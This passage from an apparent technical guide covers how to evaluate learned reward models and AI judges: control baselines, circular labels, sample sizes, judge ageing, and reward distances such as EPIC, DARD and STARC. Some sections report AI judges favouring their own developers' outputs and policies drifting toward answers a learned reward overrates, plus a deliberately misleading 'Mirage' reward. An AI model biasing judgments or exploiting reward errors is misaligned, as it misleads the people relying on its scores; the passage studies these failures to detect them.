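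The same reasoning applies when the evaluator trains a policy and measures the result. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used both controls to test a learned reward that estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They trained the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, several times with identical settings and changed only the reward. For the floor, the reward was a coin flip. This control matters because reinforcement learning can improve some models even when the reward carries no information. For the ceiling, the reward came from the answer key, which served as the reference. After 100 training steps, they tested each policy on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark:

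| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 0.65 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 3.35 |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8% | 4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 |

The gain from the coin flip was within the noise. The calibrated reward gained 4.0 of the 4.1 points between the floor and the ceiling without using the answer key. Training on the answer key left just as many answers wrong (23%), so without the ceiling, a reader might wrongly blame those errors on the calibrated reward.

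The ordinary judge used the same 27-billion-parameter base model, prompt and calibration procedure as the calibrated reward. The policy trained with the ordinary judge finished 1.3 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points higher to 3.1 points lower, so it is unclear from this experiment which reward trains the better policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with each reward only once, on one small policy and only on mathematics. Scoring the same saved policy twice gave results almost a point apart.

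The answer key is a practical ceiling rather than a strict one, because in experiments by Razin and colleagues, an imperfect reward could beat the reference early in training. Open-ended medical answers have no answer key, but the evaluator can still get a ceiling by training one policy on the reference itself. For agreement scores, the floor should be the best trivial rule the evaluator can find, such as "prefer the longer answer".

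### Independence from the models under test

If the reference and a learned reward make the same mistakes, each mistake counts as a success for the learned reward. The two can share mistakes through common training data, a common base model or a judge from the same family. A later section covers how much shared mistakes can change a verdict.

Data overlap is the easiest to test for. The evaluator searches the training and calibration data of the models under test for test cases, then recalculates the results without any that appear there. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that eight of their 500 test problems also appeared in the data used to calibrate the reward. Without those eight, the gain was 4.62 points instead of 4.65, so the overlap had little effect on the result.

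Arena (2026), which runs the voting site, found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. To test a reference for family bias, the evaluator calculates how much more often it favours each model family's outputs than the experts do. Han and Kim ran this test on their five judges. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own developers, but Haiku disfavoured them. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. The evaluator therefore needs to measure a judge's preferences even if the judge comes from an uninvolved company.

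The evaluator can check for shared mistakes directly by measuring the share of expert-labelled cases that the reference and the learned reward both get wrong. If their errors are independent, this share should be close to the product of their separate error rates. Han and Kim ran a similar check on three judges from three companies, using users' votes instead of expert labels. On the 2,351 battles where no judge called a tie, all three disagreed with the user's vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected from independent errors. Some of the excess probably comes from unusual votes, since a vote that most people would not have cast is likely to make all the good judges disagree with it. Collecting two or three expert labels per case would make this problem much smaller.

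When expert labels are scarce, a judge from another model family can help find suspicious labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small classifier on data written and labelled by a language model. A labeller from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test-set labels. The classifier was wrong on 39.9% of those disputed items and 12.2% of the rest. Some disputed items may be hard rather than mislabelled, but it makes sense for experts to check them first. Agreement between the two models does not establish that a label is correct, since no human labelled anything in this study.

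The choice of test cases can favour some models. For their harder set, Yan and colleagues selected answers on which five strong models had split three to two, and had people label them. On each answer, at least two of the five were therefore wrong, which limits their average accuracy to about 60% however good they are. Their reported scores average 60.6%. The limit doesn't apply to models that weren't used in the selection, and the best of those scored 87.9%. Comparing the five with the other models on this set is therefore unfair, even if every label is correct.

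### Labels that began as a judge's scores

Circularity is a severe loss of independence in which a judge helps create the labels that later test it or related models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) tested how well 19 models rank long AI-written research reports. Two language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, first scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and those scores determined the correct order. Three annotators who had or were studying for doctorates then ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped the unresolved cases.

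Liu, Zhong and colleagues raise the concern about circularity themselves and give three replies. First, neither of the two main scoring models is among the 19 under test, and the only overlap is GPT-4.1, which scored some reports at an early stage. Second, people verified every label. Third, the ranking of older-style reward models, which share no architecture or training data with the scoring models, also stays consistent across the parts of the benchmark.

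The first reply rules out a model being tested on its own scores, but some of the tested models are still linked to the labelling. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has the highest average, is from the same family as one of the scoring models. The three best models on pairs of reports, GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all have such links. In Kimi's case, another Kimi model helped to filter the cases. This may be a coincidence, since Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which has no such link, came within a point of Gemini on pairs, and GPT-4.1 did much worse than the Qwen models on sets of three.

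Human verification is the strongest of the replies, but its effect depends on what happens after a disagreement. Dropping a case on which people and the scoring model disagree removes a wrong label, but it also removes evidence that the scoring model makes such mistakes. The remaining cases are the ones it labels correctly, and related models probably label them correctly too. The third reply is weak because the labels in every part of the benchmark come from the same source. A model's rank could be consistent across the parts and still reflect the scoring models' preferences.

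The benchmark's main finding is that language models acting as judges beat older-style reward models on research reports. This may well be true, but circular labels could produce the same result. To test this, experts who haven't seen the scores could rank a random sample of the unfiltered reports. If the judges' lead is about as large on that sample, circularity does not explain it.

### Coverage of the outputs that trained policies produce

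A reference that passes every check on current answers can still fail on answers from a policy trained later. This is because training pushes a policy towards outputs that the learned reward scores highly, and such outputs may be rare in the labelled subset.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward lost accuracy in this way. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers to problems of mixed difficulty, then trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The reward gave the answers produced in training an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for a policy trained on the answer key, but with one run each, this difference is too small to be reliable. This was the reward under test, but a reference fitted to the same labels could fail in the same way. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating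 on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

A judge's reliability can depend as much on the subject as on the difficulty. When the underlying model gave an answer more than a 90% chance of being correct, the answer was correct 87% of the time in mathematics and 74% in programming. A judge that reads code without running it can miss a bug that appears only in unusual cases.

An evaluator can test coverage before any full training run by using the learned reward for best-of-*n* sampling from the starting policy. Experts then label a sample of the winning answers and a sample of ordinary ones. If the reference makes many more errors on the winners, it does not cover the kind of answers training will push the policy towards. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 12% from one of 25% takes about 140 labels in each group. A short training run gives a more realistic sample but takes more compute.

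### Enough labels to separate the candidates

Suppose a learned reward picks the expert's preferred answer in 75% of 300 comparisons. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. The same arithmetic applies to every subgroup on which the evaluator wants to report. The people behind *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help beyond what the user asked for, had about four human-rated items for each combination of model and situation. They acknowledge that this is too few to estimate the judge's agreement with people for each model separately.

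To compare two learned rewards, the evaluator should test both on the same items. Items on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better, so the calculation depends on the share of items, *q*, on which exactly one is right. If *d* is the true gap in accuracy, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). With *q* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives about 620 comparisons. With the same *q*, a gap of 10 points takes about 150 comparisons and a gap of 2 points about 3,900. Testing the two models on separate samples would take about 1,090 comparisons each if their accuracies were 75% and 80%.

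Evaluating many candidates requires more comparisons, because some pairs of candidates will differ by luck. Ten learned rewards make 45 pairs. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by 45, which raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 5-point gap from 620 to about 1,330.

Published comparisons often fall short of these numbers. Khan and Misri had 1,065 test items, and two of their measured differences, both 1.9 points, could still have been chance. Repeating one training run with a different random seed changed the result by 2.3 points. On the 33 sets of four reports in DeepResearch RewardBench, one version of Qwen3-235B ordered 20 sets correctly and another ordered 16. Even if the first version correctly ordered every set that the second did, a gap at least that large would arise by chance one time in eight.

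The medical plan has the same limitation. If two learned rewards differ on 20% of the answers, its reserve of 130 answers could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more, and weighting the two strata raises that threshold somewhat. Scoring all 20,000 answers with the fitted reference nearly removes the sampling error from the comparison, but the reference is wrong on 12% of the answers, so its errors alone could produce a 2-point lead.

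More verdicts from a biased judge do not help either. Han and Kim counted how many verdicts each judge needed to agree reliably with the human vote on which of two chatbots was better. On the 23 pairs where users favoured one chatbot by at least 10 points over an even split, 25 human votes were enough for 15 pairs and 100 were enough for all. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested.

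### Continued validity as newer models appear

A judge trained on older models' answers may be worse at assessing newer models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They sorted nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then used three base models and three training methods to train judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

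All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of this drop may occur because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing these judges with ones retrained on strong models' answers gives a cleaner measure, because both are tested on the same answers. The retrained judges did better on strong models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On a second benchmark, with multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drops were at most 1.8 points and the gains from retraining were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

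The groups differ in ability more than in age, and some of the weak models are newer than some of the strong ones. All nine models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so the study provides little evidence about how a judge from that period would evaluate the much stronger systems of late 2026.

New questions lowered the judges' scores more than new models did. Most judges scored between 2 and 10 points lower on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. Testing a reference on new answers to old questions will therefore probably give too favourable a result.

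Judges also lack information about recent events. In one case from DeepResearch RewardBench, two reports on Chinese films gave the correct box-office total for a 2025 release, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B flagged the figure as fabricated in only one of the reports. It apparently had no information about the film, and it also misread the Chinese unit for 100 million as a billion.

Updating a judge can take less work than replacing it. When Singh and colleagues gave three of the older judges one more round of training on strong models' answers, the judges' drop in performance from weak to strong models' answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. On weak models' answers, judges trained from the start on strong models' answers did at most 3.3 points worse than judges trained on weak models' answers, and some did better.

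An evaluator can monitor ageing by having experts label a random sample of outputs from each important new model and checking whether the reference agrees with the experts less often than it did on the original cases. With 100 labels in each group, this comparison reliably detects a fall in agreement from 88% to about 73%. Detecting a fall of 6 points, close to the largest that Singh and colleagues measured, takes about 550 labels in each group. Few evaluators can afford that many for every release, but they can pool the labels from several releases to look for a gradual decline.

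## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

An evaluator with a trusted reference reward can compare a learned reward to it without training a policy. Both rewards score the same cases, and a formula turns the two lists of scores into one number, which is 0 when the rewards agree. To choose the formula, the evaluator has to decide which differences between the lists matter.

### Why subtraction fails

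The simplest formula subtracts one reward from the other and averages the size of the differences, but it can rate an opposite reward as closer than an equivalent one. If the thermostat earns 10 points instead of 1 for each step within range, every policy's return grows tenfold and the best policy stays the same, but the two rewards differ by 9 points at each of those steps. A reward of −1 for each step within range would teach the thermostat to avoid the target, yet it differs from the original by only 2 points. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and order all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and order them in reverse.

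Dividing each reward by its typical size removes differences of scale. Potential shaping is harder to spot. It starts from any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. The reward for moving from state s to state s' then changes by

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential works like height on a hill: climbing earns points and descending costs points. Engineers use shaping to speed up training, for instance by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. It doesn't change the best policy, because whatever the policy gains on entering a state it loses again on leaving. Over a long run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in 1999 and proved that no other added term is safe in this way for every reward and every environment. With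 a discount factor below 1, adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping.

Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor λ and potential shaping:

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here (s, a, s') is a transition, meaning one step from state s through action a to state s'.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to give equivalent rewards a distance of 0. The calculation first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

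C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

S and S' are states drawn at random and independently, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. The term R(s, A, S') is the reward for taking a random action in s and moving to a random state. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average of this term by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term γR(s', A, S') cancels the potential of s' in the same way. The last term is the same for every transition and centres the result on zero.

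An example with two states and one action shows the arithmetic, although it allows only one policy. The discount factor is 0.9, the original reward is 1 for entering state 2, and the shaping potential is 10 in state 2 and 0 in state 1.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
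| 2 → 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 5 for leaving state 1, −5 for leaving state 2, and 0 overall. The canonical value for moving from state 1 to state 2 is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as under the original reward.

The calculation then compares the two canonical forms by their Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores scale, and converts it to a distance:

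D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.71, which would put them 0.38 apart. Their canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

The correlation depends on the coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions the evaluator includes and the weight each one gets. If both the coverage distribution and the random draws in the canonical form leave out a state, the rewards in that state don't affect the distance.

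EPIC can also distinguish rewards that may produce the same trained policy. The Path and Cliff rewards from the three-by-three grid have the same best route when every step goes where intended, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, which is useful when the reference itself is imperfect.

In larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from samples. On a simple task where an object moves along a line, a quick version of this estimate made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

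Correlating the returns of whole runs is simpler still, but it fails when runs start in different states, because shaping then changes each run's return by a different amount. On the same task, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while their EPIC distance was below 0.001.

### A regret bound that is usually too loose to use

A small EPIC distance guarantees a small regret. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

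regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

Regret here means the regret of the best policy for the learned reward. ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two best policies do. At every step of a run, each transition must be at most K times as likely under either policy as in the coverage distribution. K is large if either policy often makes a transition that is rare in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no value of K works and the bound gives no guarantee.

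The bound is attractive because it holds even in untested environments, but it is loose. For example, suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can stay or move in four directions, the true reward is 1 for each step that ends in a target corner, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best possible return is 100, so regret can't exceed 100. The learned reward is the same, except that it adds 0.5 for each step that ends in the opposite corner. Staying in that corner forever earns only 50 under the learned reward, so the best policy still goes straight to the target, and the regret is 0.

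Now suppose the coverage distribution gives equal weight to all 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is then 0.24. A policy that has reached the target repeats a single transition with certainty, so K is 405. The typical size of the true reward is 1/3, because one combination in nine earns a point. The bound is

16 × 405 × (1/3) × 0.24 / 0.01 ≈ 52,000

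The upper bound on regret is therefore 52,000, while the largest possible regret is 100 and the actual regret is 0. The bound would fall below 100, and so rule out some possible regrets, only if the distance were below about 0.0005.

Most of the 405 combinations are impossible, since each action leads to only one next state. Covering just the 45 possible transitions would cut K to 45, but the distance would still have to be below about 0.004. Skalse and colleagues also point out that some of EPIC's theory fails if the coverage distribution differs from the distribution used to compute the canonical form, and that second distribution includes impossible transitions.

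In practice, the bound shows that regret disappears as the distance approaches 0, but not whether a distance of 0.05 or 0.2 is acceptable. Evaluators have to determine that by experiment.

### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment in PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They tested two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one scoring only states and the other scoring states and actions. They also fitted one reward by regression to true reward values and another to preferences between short runs.

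They then measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: runs of a policy that acts at random, runs of an expert policy, and runs that switch between the two. They also trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The table gives average returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

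| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
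| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good policy and a large distance predicted a bad one. This was also true in the second maze, although all the distances were measured in the first. A policy that had only memorised the first maze would have run into the wall in the second.

The distances are less informative about small differences. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the preference reward is under all three coverage distributions, but in the second maze, policies trained on the preference reward outperformed those trained on either the regression reward or the true reward. The test was also fairly easy, since two of the learned rewards were good and two were very bad. Correlating the returns of whole runs also separated the two groups.

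Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage heads for that spot. Random exploration rarely reaches it, and the expert almost never passes it. With random coverage, Mirage is 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any learned reward. An evaluator who relied on this distance would have chosen one of the worst rewards in the table. With mixed coverage, the distance is 0.397, because the expert's actions move the point around the wall and random actions then move it off the direct route.

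Mirage's wide confidence interval was a warning sign. Under random coverage, its 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of the estimate. A few rare transitions probably accounted for nearly all of Mirage's distance. However, the interval can't reveal a flaw if the sample contains no transitions affected by it.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward was 0.705 from the true reward, almost the same distance as the state-only AIRL reward at 0.713. The Mirage reward was less than 0.0001 away.

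### Impossible transitions

The canonical form in EPIC pairs each state with randomly drawn next states, so it needs scores for many transitions that can never happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions. A reward model has no training data like their example of a home robot teleporting across a room, so its score is likely to be arbitrary, and that score affects the distance. Including impossible transitions does have a purpose, because a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another, but the model's score for such a move is useful only if the model has learned something about it.

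Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. The formula still cancels potential shaping, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are usually close together.

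DARD was tested on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under random coverage, and the average return of policies trained on it. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
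| | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| | Regression, shuffled data | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| | Regression, shuffled data | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

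The "noise" reward is a shaped copy of the true reward that gives random scores to impossible transitions. No policy can ever encounter the noise, but it raises the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward to 0.642. Wulfe and colleagues tested the explanation directly with a shuffled version of the regression reward. They trained it on the same kind of random pairings that EPIC uses, so it learned to score them. Its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls was 0.014, compared with 0.690 for the unshuffled version, although the policies trained on it were no better. Policies trained on some of the learned rewards did better on this task than policies trained on the true reward, probably because the data used to learn those rewards included shaping, which makes a reward easier to learn from.

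In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two ordinary learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, but the preference reward's policies earned 33 points, compared with 82 for the regression reward's. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preference, but you couldn't tell from this gap that one reward works and the other fails badly. Replacing the true model of the environment with a learned one changed the DARD distances very little under random coverage.

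DARD has its own weakness, which Wulfe and colleagues found in PointMaze. Under random coverage, they measured a DARD distance of 0.195 for a regression reward whose EPIC distance was only 0.015. Each step in PointMaze is so short that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, so subtracting the neighbours' average removes most of the signal and leaves the reward model's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They recommend DARD only where nearby transitions have clearly different rewards and the environment will stay much the same after deployment.

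### STARC and bounds from both sides

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues based on how a reward ranks all policies. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by scale, potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. For example, suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for X and 0 for Y has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for both, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. S'-redistribution also covers impossible transitions, which can carry any reward because they never happen.

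A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Apply a linear canonicalisation function c that removes potential shaping and S'-redistribution and nothing else.
2. Divide the result by its size n, unless it is zero, to remove differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance m between the two standardised rewards.

In symbols, d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)). The size n can be any norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares. The distance m must stay within constant factors of a norm.

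One canonicalisation function that is practical to compute is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where S' is a next state produced by the environment and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random. The result measures how much better an action is than what the fixed policy would normally do. An evaluator can estimate it from sampled transitions without knowing the formula behind the environment.

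Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a reward distance. Suppose training moves a system from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. The true reward R₁ may rate it lower, and the loss is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). They measure this loss against the range of R₁, which is the gap in true return between the best and the worst policy. A distance is sound if some constant U guarantees, for every such pair of policies, that

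loss ≤ U · range · d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if some constant L guarantees that at least one such pair exists with

loss ≥ L · range · d(R₁, R₂)

With a sound distance, a small value rules out a large loss. With a complete distance, a large value means that some step the learned reward approves of would be costly. (Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.)

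Every STARC distance is both sound and complete, for a geometric reason. A policy makes each transition with some discounted frequency, and its return is the sum of each transition's frequency times its reward. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of frequencies, and policies further along it have higher returns. STARC removes everything that can't affect the order of policies and in effect measures the angle between the two remaining directions. If the angle is small, a policy change that raises the learned return can't lower the true return much, but if it is large, some pair of policies differs meaningfully in true return while having the same learned return.

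EPIC is not sound in this sense. Two reward functions can be opposite on every possible transition but assign the same huge value to one impossible transition. That shared value dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, although the best policy for one reward function is the worst for the other. The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds because the huge value also increases ‖R‖₂, but this makes the bound too large to rule anything out.

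EPIC is not complete either. Suppose two rewards are zero except when the agent takes action a in state 1. The first gives 1 point if the agent then stays in state 1 and 0.1 if it moves to state 2, and the second swaps these amounts. Under both rewards, a policy scores higher if it takes action a in state 1 more often, so they order policies identically in every environment. But rescaling and shaping can't turn one reward into the other, so the EPIC distance between them is above 0.

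Because the evaluator calculates a STARC distance for one particular environment, these results are compatible with a remark by Gleave and colleagues that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. They imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If the reward doesn't depend on the action itself, all policies earn the same return and regret is always 0, however different the rewards are. A distance that ignores the environment can't take account of this. A STARC distance does, because canonicalisation here turns both rewards into zero, which makes the distance 0 as well.

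The two papers also define regret differently. Gleave and colleagues compare only the best policies for the two rewards, while completeness concerns the worst pair of policies. In the grid with the extra reward in the opposite corner, both rewards have the same best policy. But suppose the agent starts in that corner, and a half-trained policy reaches the target late and collects 40 points there, while another policy stays in the starting corner forever. The second policy scores higher under the learned reward, with 50 points, but its true return is 0. This is a risk if training stops early or gets stuck.

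Getting the lower bound therefore means recalculating the STARC distance whenever the environment changes, whereas one EPIC distance gives an upper bound for every environment that the coverage distribution covers. The theorems also show that U and L exist but don't give their sizes. In a big environment, the two bounds could be very far apart.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. Using the same norm throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Without any canonicalisation it was 0.618, so removing shaping made a larger difference than the choice among the three methods. The choice of norm also mattered, and one poor combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

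These environments were small enough to calculate distances exactly, but distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, where the maximum is 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.90 might reject a perfect reward. Measuring the distance between the reference and a shaped copy would show how much of any estimate is noise.

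### What changes for language models

The papers that introduced EPIC, DARD and STARC tested them on grids, random environments and simulated movement, but not on language models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described training a policy as the prevalent test, so direct distances have not replaced it. More often, evaluators of language reward models check only whether the model ranks pairs of answers correctly.

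The mathematics is simpler for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, because the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the run then ends. Potential shaping reduces to adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Such amounts are common in learned rewards because comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine them. To remove them, the evaluator can sample several answers to each prompt and subtract the prompt's average score from each answer's score. The STARC formula above reduces to this subtraction in this setting.

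Suppose the reference reward scores two answers to one medical question 1 and 3, and two answers to another question 2 and 4. A learned reward scores the first pair 11 and 13 and the second pair 2 and 4. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.24, which suggests that the learned reward tends to favor worse answers. If we subtract each reward's average for each question, both sets of scores become −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the distance is 0.

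These averages should use answers to the prompt in question. If the evaluator paired prompts and answers at random, as in EPIC, a question about insulin could get an answer about a broken ankle. Such a pairing is unrealistic, like a robot teleporting, and a reward model trained on relevant answers may score it arbitrarily.

Ignoring scale is also riskier here. If developers multiply the reward by ten but keep the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, the penalty has less effect and the best policy changes. Scale can affect learning speed too, as Razin and colleagues found with their compressed reward. An evaluator should therefore report the typical spread of scores within a prompt alongside any distance that ignores scale.

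Coverage is the hardest problem. There are so many possible answers that weighting them equally would make K astronomical. Using the starting model's own answers is more practical. With best-of-*n* sampling, K is then at most *n*, because the system is at most *n* times as likely to return a given answer as the model is to write it in one attempt. An argument similar to Gleave and colleagues' proof shows that choosing by the learned reward instead of the true one loses at most 2*n* times the average absolute difference between the two rewards on the starting model's answers. For *n* = 16 and an average difference of 0.1 points, the loss is at most 3.2 points, which is a weak guarantee if the scale runs from 1 to 5.

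Reinforcement learning has no such limit. An answer that the starting model would write once in a million attempts can become common after training, and a learned reward may overrate that answer, as Mirage overrates one spot in the maze. Including answers from a short training run reduces this risk, but the purpose of a direct comparison was to avoid such training.

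## Ranking accuracy and how well it predicts the results of training

Counting correct rankings is simpler than calculating distances. An evaluator takes a set of labelled comparisons, has the learned reward score both answers in each one, and reports the share in which the preferred answer scores higher:

ranking accuracy = comparisons ranked correctly / all comparisons

If experts compared 320 pairs of medical answers and the learned reward ranks 240 of the pairs the same way, its ranking accuracy is 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Some benchmarks compare one good answer with three bad ones and count a success only if the good answer scores higher than all three, which lowers the guessing score to 25%.

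Ranking accuracy is popular because experts only have to say which answer is better. Nobody has to remove differences of scale or prompt-dependent offsets, because neither changes the order of two answers to the same prompt. However, ranking accuracy ignores the size of an error. It penalizes a reward model as much for narrowly misordering two good answers as for scoring a dangerous answer far above a safe one.

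### Two benchmarks and their labels

Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from two kinds of label. The human-preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena. The correctness part uses questions from public tests of mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Language models wrote 32 answers to each question, and a program marked each one right or wrong. Because the first part measures agreement with voters and the second measures agreement with the program's marks, a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other.

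Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, preferred labels with a right answer, because preference votes are subjective. About 70% of their prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the source of the label differs by domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What decides the label |
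|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with written rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | Bad answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks |

The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't score one right answer, such as red, much higher than another, such as green.

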